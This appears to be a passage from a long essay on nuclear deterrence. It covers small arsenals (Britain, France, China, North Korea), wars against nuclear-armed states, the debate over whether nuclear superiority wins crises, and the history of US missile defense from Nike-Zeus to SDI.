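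A state relies on minimal deterrence when it keeps the smallest arsenal it thinks will deter. Erästö (2022), in *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'*, cites a theoretical minimum of two weapons, one that the enemy might destroy and one that it knows it cannot. In practice states want many more, but Erästö argues that whether weapons survive an attack depends mainly on how a state hides and protects them, not on how many it has.

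### Britain and France

Britain tested its first nuclear bomb in 1952 and at first relied on bombers. In 1968 it began patrols with submarines carrying American Polaris missiles. Its four submarines were enough to keep at least one hidden at sea at all times. Each carried 16 missiles, and each missile released three warheads of about 200 kilotons around a single target. One submarine therefore carried the equivalent of about 16 one-megaton warheads, using the standard conversion of raising each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. That is less than a sixth of the smallest attack in the Pentagon's table.

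British planners therefore adopted the "Moscow criterion", which required Britain to be able to destroy the Soviet capital without American help. NATO's target list included more than 18,500 places during the Cold War, according to SIPRI's *NATO Trident Report*, but Britain based its national plan on Moscow.

This made Britain's deterrent vulnerable to a defense of Moscow alone. The Soviet Union put 64 nuclear-armed interceptors around the city. American planners could overwhelm them with warheads, but Britain could count on having only one submarine ready, as RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* explains. Britain responded with Chevaline, a secret program that replaced one of each missile's three warheads with decoys and hardened the other two. It cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982.

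Ministers disagreed about whether Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow. In 1977 the foreign secretary, David Owen, argued that it did not, and the chancellor, Denis Healey, doubted that Chevaline was worth more money. They met the prime minister in October and agreed to have the requirement studied, according to Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012). If Waltz was right that threatening a few provincial cities was enough, then Owen was right too, and Britain could have aimed at cities without interceptors. But the Soviet government, which ran the country from Moscow, may have valued the capital and its own survival far more than any other city. Britain kept Chevaline and later bought the larger Trident missile. It now has about 225 warheads.

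France tested its first bomb in 1960 and put Mirage IV bombers on alert in 1964. It had only a few dozen bombers, on a handful of airfields that the Soviet Union could have attacked with little warning. The force became much harder to destroy after France put missiles in silos in the south in 1971 and sent its first missile submarine on patrol in January 1972. France had about 290 warheads in 2025.

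The Soviet Union took the British and French nuclear forces seriously in arms control talks. In December 1982 its leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the combined British and French total. The Western governments refused to count British and French missiles in a Soviet-American agreement. Andropov may have wanted mainly to keep new American missiles out of Europe, but he evidently thought the two small arsenals were worth counting.

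It is hard to say whether the British and French arsenals deterred anything, because Soviet leaders could never have attacked either country without risking war with the United States. American protection also covered both countries while their own forces were small and exposed.

### China's dangerous years

China had no such protection. It had fallen out with the Soviet Union, which had helped start its nuclear program, and American officials thought about destroying the program before it produced a bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that Kennedy and his advisers considered air strikes and covert paramilitary operations, and discussed possible attacks with officials from Taiwan.

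In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

That October a State Department study reached a calmer conclusion. It found that a bomb would have direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. But the United States could do far more harm to China than China could do in return, and the study concluded that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". It predicted that China would fight the same border wars and support revolutionaries as before, and it recommended no change in policy (*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, The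 Diplomat, 2017).

In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A strike might have failed anyway. American intelligence expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so bombers might have concentrated on the wrong plants.

China came closer to being attacked five years later, when it already had nuclear weapons. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March 1969, and fighting spread along the border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear facilities. Other hints of an attack appeared in the press. China had bombers and some missiles that could reach cities in the Soviet Far East, but nothing that could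 reliably hit Moscow.

Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, put their forces on alert, and agree to border talks they had been avoiding. The Soviet Union never attacked, perhaps because a few Chinese weapons might have survived. It also had to consider a long ground war against the world's most populous country, and the Nixon administration had made clear that it did not want China defeated. The episode is mixed evidence for the equalizing view, because China's small arsenal may have helped prevent an attack but did not stop a stronger state from frightening China into negotiating.

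China first deployed a missile that could reach all of the continental United States in 1981, seventeen years after its first nuclear test. Until then it could threaten only American bases and allies in Asia. It hid missiles in caves and tunnels, and later put more of them on mobile launchers, so that an attacker could not be sure of finding them all. In 2012 it probably still had only about 30 missiles that could reach the continental United States, according to Forsyth (2012), *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*. The United States had some 450 land-based missiles, as well as submarines and bombers. Despite this gap, China kept building up its other forces and extending its influence, so Forsyth thought it was behaving as if its small arsenal was enough.

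China, the country analysts most often used as an example of minimal deterrence, has been moving away from it. Its arsenal, which Erästö put at under 300 warheads until recently, reached about 600 by 2025. It has also built hundreds of new silos, partly in response to the danger of an American disarming strike. Chinese leaders may have stopped trusting a small force to survive, or they may now want a larger role in Asia and more weapons than survival alone would require.

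### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest test of the view that nuclear weapons equalize power because it is much weaker than its main opponent. Its economy is smaller than most American states' economies, and it has no nuclear ally with forces on its soil. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and its first intercontinental missiles in 2017. By 2025 it had perhaps 50 warheads.

North Korea's artillery helped protect it from attack in the years before its first nuclear test. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea could make plutonium. American commanders expected such an attack to start a war in which North Korean guns near the border would shell Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its program, though the agreement later collapsed. Iran could not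 threaten comparable damage when the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear facilities.

North Korea now protects its missiles by moving them between tunnels on large trucks. Its newer missiles use solid fuel, so crews spend less time in the open preparing a launch. A 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law is meant to discourage an attack on Kim Jong Un, but it makes an accidental launch more likely.

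The United States responded to North Korea's new missiles with sanctions, more missile defenses and talk of a limited "bloody nose" strike. President Trump threatened "fire and fury" in 2017, then met Kim Jong Un three times in the next two years without getting him to give up his weapons. South Korea built up conventional missiles to strike the North's launchers and leaders.

Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a state able to cause one nuclear explosion in an American city, even by smuggling a bomb in, may be safe from American nuclear threats. Boyd's evidence was that American leaders describe a single terrorist bomb as an almost unimaginable disaster, and that the government has installed some 1,400 radiation detectors at its ports to prevent such an attack.

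But a government that spends money to avoid a danger might still risk it for something important. People who install smoke alarms sometimes run into burning houses to save a child. Boyd considered this objection but thought leaders were unlikely to hold such different attitudes to the same explosion. His argument is more convincing for a war that the United States could choose to avoid, such as an invasion to overthrow Kim, than for one it thought it had to fight.

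North Korea's survival is weak evidence that its nuclear weapons deter invasion, because nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery, its treaty with China and the destruction a second Korean war would cause were already strong reasons to leave it alone. Nuclear weapons may have strengthened its deterrent mainly by putting American cities at risk too.

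### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every kind of attack. In several wars since 1973, enemies have attacked nuclear-armed states or territory they held.

| Date | State attacked | Attacker | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Israel | Egypt and Syria | Invaded land that Israel had occupied since 1967 |
| 1982 | Britain | Argentina | Seized the Falkland Islands |
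| 1999 | India | Pakistan | Occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir |
| May 2025 | Pakistan and India | Each other | Exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days |
| From 2022 | Russia | Ukraine, after Russia invaded it | Struck refineries, air bases and Moscow itself, and held part of the Kursk region from August 2024 |

Egypt, Syria, Argentina and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but they seem to have reasoned that their nuclear-armed enemies would not use them over the interests at stake, and they were right. Britain sent a fleet 8,000 miles to retake the Falklands with conventional weapons. In the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*, the damage Britain could do (*D*) was enormous, but the probability (*p*) that it would destroy Argentine cities over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants was close to zero.

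The size of the arsenal made little difference. Russia had more than 4,000 usable warheads when Ukrainian drones, hidden in trucks, damaged or destroyed some of its strategic bombers in June 2025. Its published doctrine listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones. The raid did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate because it left the country's submarines and land-based missiles untouched.

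Egypt and Syria came closer to threatening a vital interest when they attacked Israel in 1973. Israel probably had a few nuclear weapons by then, though it had never admitted it. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wanted to cross the Suez Canal and force negotiations over Sinai, which did not require conquering Israel. But on the second day, with Syrian tanks advancing on the Golan Heights, Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. An attacker with limited aims can still frighten its victim into considering nuclear weapons, because the victim does not know where the attack will stop.

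The fighting between India and Pakistan is the most informative case because India could plausibly have used much more force than it did. In 1971, before either country had a nuclear arsenal, India helped to split Pakistan in two. Indian leaders became more careful after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. When Pakistani troops seized heights on India's side of the Line of Control in Kashmir in 1999, India lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out. It still ordered its air force not to cross the line, even though this made the troops harder to dislodge.

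In 2019 India bombed a site inside Pakistan proper. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, it went further, striking targets in Pakistan's Punjab heartland and then several air bases, one of them close to the military's headquarters. Each country had around 170 warheads. Pakistan's arsenal probably still rules out an Indian invasion on the scale of 1971, but it no longer prevents air strikes on important bases.

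Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small one. Pakistan could use its bomb as cover for the operation at Kargil, and India could later test how much force it could use in reply. The danger is that neither side knows exactly how far it can go before the other uses nuclear weapons.

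These wars are good evidence that nuclear weapons do little to protect minor interests, but weaker evidence that they protect a state's survival. Argentina could not have conquered Britain, and Ukraine could not have conquered Russia, even if the defenders had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can explain an attacker's restraint only if the attacker might otherwise have wanted, and been able, to do more.

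### Was major war already obsolete?

The political scientist John Mueller thought that nuclear weapons contributed little even to the long peace between the superpowers. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union had both come out of that war as great powers and were fairly content with what they had. Soviet leaders expected communism to spread through revolution, not a direct attack on the West, and a long conventional war against the American economy was already a terrible prospect. Nuclear weapons made war even worse, but Mueller compared this to the difference between jumping from a fifth-floor window and a fiftieth-floor one, since few people who want to live would do either.

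John Mueller argued that war between developed countries was going out of fashion, as dueling and slavery had. On this view, nobody would have attacked the small nuclear states even if they had no nuclear weapons.

Jervis replied, much as Lieber and Press later would, that leaders can hope to win a conventional war and escape the worst of it, but not a nuclear one. Hitler, for example, started a war twenty years after the last one had killed millions of Germans. The fear of conventional war also depends on the balance of forces, so it protects a weak country much less than a strong one. Mueller's argument is therefore more persuasive about the superpowers than about a state such as North Korea or Pakistan facing a much stronger enemy.

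Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens Mueller's claim that major war was obsolete, though he was writing mainly about war among the most developed countries. Russia tried to seize the capital of a country of about 40 million people that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally bound to defend it. It has not invaded any member of NATO, including the Baltic states, which are much smaller and easier to overrun. Mueller could answer that NATO's conventional strength explains the difference, and that Western governments would have kept their troops out of Ukraine even if Russia had no bomb. But President Biden cited the danger of a third world war when he ruled out sending American forces to fight Russia.

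## Whether more weapons bought more influence

If a small arsenal that can survive an attack is enough, a much larger one should add little influence in a dispute with another nuclear state. Many American officials have disagreed. In 2023 a bipartisan commission told Congress that dealing with Russia and China together would require a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, blame such advice partly on a misreading of past crises. Other scholars think the same crises show that superiority does give a state more influence.

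### Two theories of who backs down

A nuclear crisis can end in war even if neither government chooses it. Each side can blockade a coast or put its bombers on alert, and each step raises the chance that an accident or a frightened officer will start one. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this kind of contest, known as brinkmanship. The side that can tolerate more risk should win, because the other gives way first.

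Let *V* be the value of winning the dispute, *D* the damage a nuclear war would do, and *r* the risk of war. If backing down counts as zero, standing firm is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *r*) × *V* > *r* × *D*, or *r* < *V* / (*V* + *D*)

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a state with nuclear superiority will accept a higher risk of war. With more warheads, it can destroy more of its enemy's forces, so it expects to lose less. Suppose two states each value a disputed territory at one city, and the superior state expects to lose 20 cities in a war while the inferior state expects to lose 100. The superior state should stand firm until the risk of war reaches about 5 percent, but the inferior state should back down at 1 percent.

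The rival theory is that the stakes matter more than the arsenals. If the inferior state values the territory at five cities instead of one, its limit also rises to about 5 percent and the other state's advantage disappears. Leaders may also see no real difference between losing 20 cities and losing 100, since either could end their country. Charles Glaser made this argument against Kroenig's later book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and Pegahi, 2019), writing that after tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, differences based on the size of the attack are probably illusory.

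Preble and Ruiz repeat a logical objection from the political scientist Todd Sechser. If arsenals decide crises and both sides know the balance, the weaker side should concede before a crisis begins. But a crisis can still happen, because each side may know the other's arsenal without knowing how much the other values what is in dispute. Preble and Ruiz also see a contradiction in Kroenig's emphasis on both destroying weapons and counting deaths. This objection is weaker, because destroying an enemy's weapons is one way to reduce deaths on one's own side.

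### What the statistics show

The debate centers on three studies: Kroenig's article, *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), and *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, which Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published in the same 2013 journal issue as Kroenig's article.

| Study | Evidence | What counts as success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | International crises, 1945–2000 | A state prevails in the crisis | Nuclear states do better against non-nuclear opponents than states do when both sides have the bomb |
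| Kroenig | 26 confrontations between nuclear states, 1946–2001 | A state wins the crisis outright | The state with more warheads wins more often |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 | The target gives in to a demand | Threats by nuclear states succeed no more often than threats by others |

Only Kroenig's study is mainly about the balance between two nuclear states. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he reported that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

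In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalyzed Kroenig's 2013 data and found his result fragile. Social scientists usually accept a finding if a pattern that strong would appear by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Kroenig's figure was 0.3 percent, but his data file had sorted the 26 confrontations into only 17 groups, which made the result look more certain than it was. Correcting this error raised the figure to 3.9 percent, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2 percent.

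The result also depended on disputed judgments about history. Kroenig treated the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory. Higgins and colleagues called it a stalemate, because Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. They also wanted to drop France from the data on the 1961 Berlin crisis, because France had no usable nuclear weapons yet, and to treat India and Pakistan as roughly equal in 1999 and 2001. Even if each of their seven proposed changes had only about a 5 percent chance of being right, Kroenig's result would no longer be statistically significant, even at the looser 10 percent level.

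A more basic problem is that the state with more warheads nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. Higgins and colleagues found only two exceptions among the 52 observations (each confrontation appears twice, once from each side). A statistical model therefore has almost no data for separating the effects of the two advantages.

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having a second-strike force. That fits the view that nuclear weapons equalized power, though they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. The reanalysis shows that Kroenig's evidence is too weak to establish an effect of superiority, but it does not rule one out, because the range of plausible estimates is very wide.

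### Why the studies disagree

Beardsley and Asal found that the bomb helps against non-nuclear states, while Sechser and Fuhrmann found that it doesn't. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Beardsley and Asal looked at whether a state prevailed in a crisis, which it can do by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only cases in which one state demanded a change and the other complied. Both findings could be right if nuclear weapons are better for deterrence than for compellence.

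According to Preble and Ruiz, Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book reported that nuclear states succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts to coerce non-nuclear states, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. It is more likely that nuclear states make harder demands, or make them of more stubborn opponents, than that getting the bomb halves a country's chances.

Kroenig doubted Sechser and Fuhrmann's data because they showed no benefit even from conventional military strength. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that bargaining theory predicts this, since strong states can ask for more. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, accepted the reply but noted that it undermines their conclusion about nuclear weapons. Suppose a weak state demands fishing rights and a strong one demands a province, and each has a 30 percent chance of success. The strong state can expect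 to gain much more, even though the success rates are the same.

The data also leave out disputes that never became crises. If a country drops a claim because its rival has more warheads, superiority has worked, but no crisis appears in the record. A state with fewer warheads that enters a crisis anyway may care unusually strongly about the issue, which would make superiority look less useful than it is. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies neglect this kind of selection and that both sides of the debate have therefore drawn unwarranted conclusions.

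Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald offer another explanation in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019). They argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, so an average across them depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes. If so, studying one crisis closely may be more useful than running another regression.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites that Soviet troops were building for nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, surrounded the island with warships and prepared an invasion. After nearly two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

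Estimates of the two arsenals vary, but the American lead was very large.

| October 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads of all kinds | About 26,000 | About 3,300 |
| Intercontinental missiles | About 180 | Perhaps 20 to 40 |
| Long-range bombers | More than 1,300 | About 150 |
| Missiles on submarines | More than 100 | About 100, with short ranges |

The missiles in Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could reach the United States. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that, besides protecting Cuba, they would have "equalized" what the West called the balance of power. American superiority therefore seems to have been one cause of the crisis.

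Kennedy's remarks support both sides. Preble and Ruiz quote him as saying on the first day of the crisis, "They’ve got enough to blow us up now anyway." He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. But two weeks before the crisis, he had said it might be better to have a confrontation over Berlin soon, while the military balance still favored the United States. Brendan Green and Austin Long cite that remark in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019) and argue that Kennedy had built his Berlin policy on nuclear superiority.

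Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about how much the lead mattered. Carl Kaysen, who had helped sketch a possible first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961, later said that the United States had "a highly confident first strike." But the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy in 1961 to expect some Soviet weapons to hit the United States even if it attacked first. Two decades after the Cuban crisis, McNamara and Bundy said that superiority had not mattered in it. Green and Long discount this testimony because McNamara and Bundy were by then campaigning for particular nuclear policies and had spoken more favorably of superiority in 1962.

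### Superiority, local strength or stakes?

According to the superiority reading, Khrushchev gave way because the Soviet Union would have suffered far more than the United States in a nuclear war. Kennedy feared war too, but that is consistent with the theory as long as Khrushchev was more afraid. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American official afterward that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Moscow then greatly enlarged its missile force.

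A second explanation for why the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba is the strength of American conventional forces in the region. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, and the Soviet Union could not have broken the blockade or reinforced the island against an invasion. Khrushchev would have had to start a wider war to keep the missiles there.

In Berlin, unlike in Cuba, the Soviet Union had the local advantage. Khrushchev had demanded since 1958 that Western troops leave the city, but he let his deadlines pass without forcing them out. He also left West Berlin alone in October 1962, although Kennedy's advisers feared he would retaliate there over Cuba. Local strength cannot explain Soviet caution in both Cuba and Berlin. American nuclear superiority could explain it, but so could the advantage of defending what one already holds.

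The third reading, based on the stakes, best explains the terms of the settlement. Kennedy cared a great deal about removing missiles from Cuba and much less about keeping obsolete ones in Turkey. Khrushchev could give up the missiles in Cuba and still protect the Cuban government. Bundy warned Kennedy that trading away the missiles in Turkey would destroy the allies' confidence in American protection. Kennedy offered the trade anyway, which is hard to explain if nuclear superiority was decisive.

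Kennedy could have made the secret concession to end the crisis more quickly and safely, even if he expected to win. But the concession affects how scholars should count the result. Kroenig counted only outright victories as successes, so if the crisis ended in a compromise, neither side succeeded. Kyle Beardsley pointed out in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that it also isn't obvious who the challenger was. Khrushchev changed the situation by sending the missiles, and Kennedy then demanded that he remove them.

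American superiority probably made Khrushchev more cautious, but it is hard to say how much it added to the pressure from the blockade and the threat of invasion. American superiority did not make Kennedy confident enough to refuse a compromise.

### How far the equality extends

The Cuban missile crisis is a poor test of Waltz's claim that extra warheads are useless against a second-strike force, because the Soviet force in 1962 might not have survived an American attack. Waltz accepted that a lead large enough to disarm a rival could matter, even if a lead of 10,000 warheads to 6,000 does not.

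Even against vulnerable arsenals, the superior state's gains were limited. The Soviet Union removed weapons it had only just installed in Cuba, but Cuba's government survived. China agreed to border talks in 1969 but kept its troops on the disputed island. The stronger state did not take territory or force a change of government in either crisis. This is reasonable evidence that a small arsenal protects a country's most important interests, though the stronger side may not have wanted to do either. The evidence is much weaker on whether a larger arsenal helps in minor disputes, where governments may concede quietly.

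More records from the weaker side would help most. If Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani documents showed leaders abandoning a plan because their rival had more warheads, and not because they feared nuclear war in general or a conventional defeat, that would be strong evidence that superiority brought influence. Researchers could also compare disputes between the same two countries over similar issues, before and after a large change in the nuclear balance. The best test would be a crisis in which a country with more nuclear weapons but weaker conventional forces faced a rival whose arsenal could survive an attack. The United States was arguably in that position in Europe in the late 1960s, but there was no major crisis over Berlin in those years.

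## The attempt to build a missile defense

According to the equalizing view, a strong state cannot use its extra wealth to make itself safe from a weak one. A working missile defense would change that. It would help rich states most, because they could afford to build one and a poor rival would have few missiles for it to stop. The United States has been trying to build one for more than 65 years, at a cost of about $400 billion in 2020 dollars, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The society concluded that nobody has shown any of the resulting systems to be effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

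A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The defense could try to stop it in any of three phases of its flight.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defense | What hurts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the rocket burns | 3 to 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and warheads and decoys are still on board | Interceptors must already be near the launch site |
| Midcourse, in space | 20 to 30 minutes | There may be time for more than one shot | Light decoys travel exactly as warheads do |
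| Terminal, back in the air | Under a minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each site can protect only a small area |

American engineers have moved from one phase to another as each approach ran into trouble.

### Nike-Zeus and Nike-X

The US Army developed its first missile defense system, Nike-Zeus, in the late 1950s. The Zeus missile carried a 400-kiloton warhead, so it only had to get near its target. In 1962, Zeus missiles fired from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, passed close enough to dummy warheads launched from California that a live Zeus warhead could have destroyed them.

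An attack with several warheads at once would have been much harder to stop. Zeus relied on motor-driven radar dishes. Each interception took one radar to follow the target and another to guide the interceptor, so a site with a handful of radars could engage only a handful of warheads at a time, and an attacker could beat it by sending more.

Decoys made this worse. In space, where there is no air to slow it, a metal-coated balloon weighing a few pounds follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds, and it can look much the same on radar. An attacker can also put the warhead inside one of many balloons, so that the defense has to work out which one holds it. The light objects slow down and burn up once they reach the atmosphere. But Zeus was too slow to wait for this, so its crews would have had to fire while the warheads and decoys were still mixed together in space.

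In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided not to deploy Zeus and to develop a successor, Nike-X, which addressed both problems. Its phased-array radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects at once. Its new short-range missile, Sprint, reached about ten times the speed of sound in five seconds, so crews could wait for the atmosphere to strip away the light decoys and still hit the warhead before it reached the ground.

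The Sprint interceptor had a range of only about 25 miles, so nearly every city would have needed its own battery, and an attacker could concentrate on cities that had none. In early 1967 McNamara told Congress that a heavy Nike-X defense could cut American deaths in a nuclear war from about 120 million to between 30 and 40 million if the Soviet Union did not respond. But he expected the Soviets to add more missiles, multiple warheads and better decoys, which would reverse most of that reduction.

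### Sentinel and the case against it

McNamara did not want to build a defense against the Soviet Union, but Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing President Johnson to build some kind of missile defense. In September 1967 McNamara announced a thinner system called Sentinel, meant to protect the whole country from the few missiles China might have in the 1970s. Sentinel would rely mainly on Spartan, an enlarged Zeus with a warhead of several megatons that could destroy targets in space with X-rays.

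Spartan therefore had to deal with decoys again. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had both advised the government on weapons, explained in *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems*, an article for Scientific American, how even China might defeat Sentinel cheaply. It could use:

- **Chaff.** A wire about half as long as a radar's waves reflects them strongly. A missile can scatter millions of short, thin wires, creating a cloud that hides the warhead somewhere inside it.
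- **Balloons and jammers.** Balloons add false targets, while small transmitters drown out the radar's echoes.
- **Blackout.** A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air over a wide area. The freed electrons absorb and bend radar waves, so the defense may not be able to see through the region for several minutes. The attacker can set off one warhead early to hide the rest.

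The defenders' own nuclear interceptors could also black out their radar, so each successful shot might make the next one harder. Today's American interceptors destroy warheads by colliding with them, which doesn't cause blackout, but an attacker can still cause it by detonating one of its own warheads.

Supporters of Sentinel could reply that China would need years to develop good decoys. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole continental United States until 1981, so for most of the 1970s Sentinel would have had no such missiles to intercept. The physicists' argument still applied to any later Chinese force, because an attacker can design its decoys after seeing what kind of defense it faces.

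### Safeguard's four months

Sentinel also drew objections from residents of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities it was supposed to protect, who did not want nuclear missiles in their suburbs. In 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved most of it to the northern plains, where it would protect American missiles in their silos.

Defending missile silos was much easier than defending cities, because a silo defense can let many warheads through and still succeed, as long as enough missiles survive to retaliate, while a city defense fails if even one gets through. Silos can also withstand anything but a close hit, so the defense can wait longer before firing. Even so, the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard in August 1969, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

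The army built one site, in North Dakota, with 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors. The program cost about $6 billion. The site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. The army turned off most of it in February 1976.

By then the Soviet Union was deploying missiles that carried several warheads each, so a small fraction of its force could use up 100 interceptors. The site also depended on two large radars. If the first few warheads destroyed or blinded them, the interceptors would have been useless. The army knew this and devoted much of the site's defense to protecting the radars.

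### The Moscow system

The Soviet Union had an early lead in missile defense. In March 1961 one of its interceptors used conventional explosives to destroy the warhead of a medium-range missile over Kazakhstan. It then built the system of 64 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow that Britain later spent about £1 billion to get past.

The United States could counter Moscow's missile defense by sending more missiles. *The Protection Paradox* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris, 2004) reports that by 1968 American planners had assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles to overwhelm it. Even if every Soviet interceptor had stopped a warhead, dozens would have remained, each with a yield of roughly a megaton. The defenses probably made the Moscow area more dangerous in a nuclear war.

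Missile defense matters so much to the argument about equality because a mediocre defense can undermine a small arsenal such as Britain's while having little effect on a superpower's. Russia still keeps a newer version of the system, with about 68 nuclear-armed interceptors.

### What it costs to cancel a warhead

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. An example with invented prices shows how high it can get. Suppose an interceptor costs $75 million and the defender fires four at each warhead to be reasonably sure of hitting it. Canceling one more warhead then costs $300 million, not counting radars. If the attacker can add the warhead and its share of a missile for $50 million, the ratio is 6 to 1.

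If the attacker adds a $1 million decoy that the defender can't tell from a warhead, the defender needs four more interceptors. It then spends $600 million to answer $51 million, a ratio of about 12 to 1. A cheap decoy can therefore do more to defeat a defense than an expensive missile. If the defender finds a reliable way to spot the decoy, the ratio falls back to about 6 to 1.

A high cost ratio doesn't rule out every defense. It matters most when both sides have similar budgets. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could outspend North Korea at 12 to 1 or even 100 to 1, but it could not do the same against China. A country might also gladly pay $300 million, or far more, to save a city, but the protection won't last if its rival can afford to keep adding warheads.

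### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In June 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defenses would only make both countries build more missiles. Kosygin reportedly answered that defense was moral and offense was immoral. Five years later the Soviet government accepted strict limits on defense.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defenses but allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow and the United States the one in North Dakota. The treaty also banned developing or testing defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and restricted large radars that might guide a nationwide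 system.

The treaty rested on the idea that defenses provoke larger arsenals. If one side can stop some of the other's warheads, the other will add more. It may add more than it needs, because its planners must guess what the defense could do ten years later. The American Physical Society pointed out that a defense against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but it affects the arms race immediately.

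The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The Moscow system led Britain to develop Chevaline and helped American officials justify missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the United States began deploying in 1970. But the extra warheads also let each missile attack more targets, which was attractive whether or not Moscow had a defense. The treaty also did not stop the growth in warheads, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the decade after 1970. The growth might have been faster without limits on defense, but that is hard to show.

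The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russian and American arsenals kept shrinking for years afterward, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that missile defenses lead to larger arsenals. But in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, as a response to the withdrawal. Russia might have wanted some of them anyway, but their odd designs are easier to explain as ways around a missile defense than as ways to do more damage.

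### From lasers to Brilliant Pebbles

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) attributed the return of such ambitions to a conservative turn in American politics, growing fear of Soviet forces, and advances in defense and command technology. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), turned to intercepting missiles in their boost phase, when destroying one rocket destroys all the warheads and decoys it carries.

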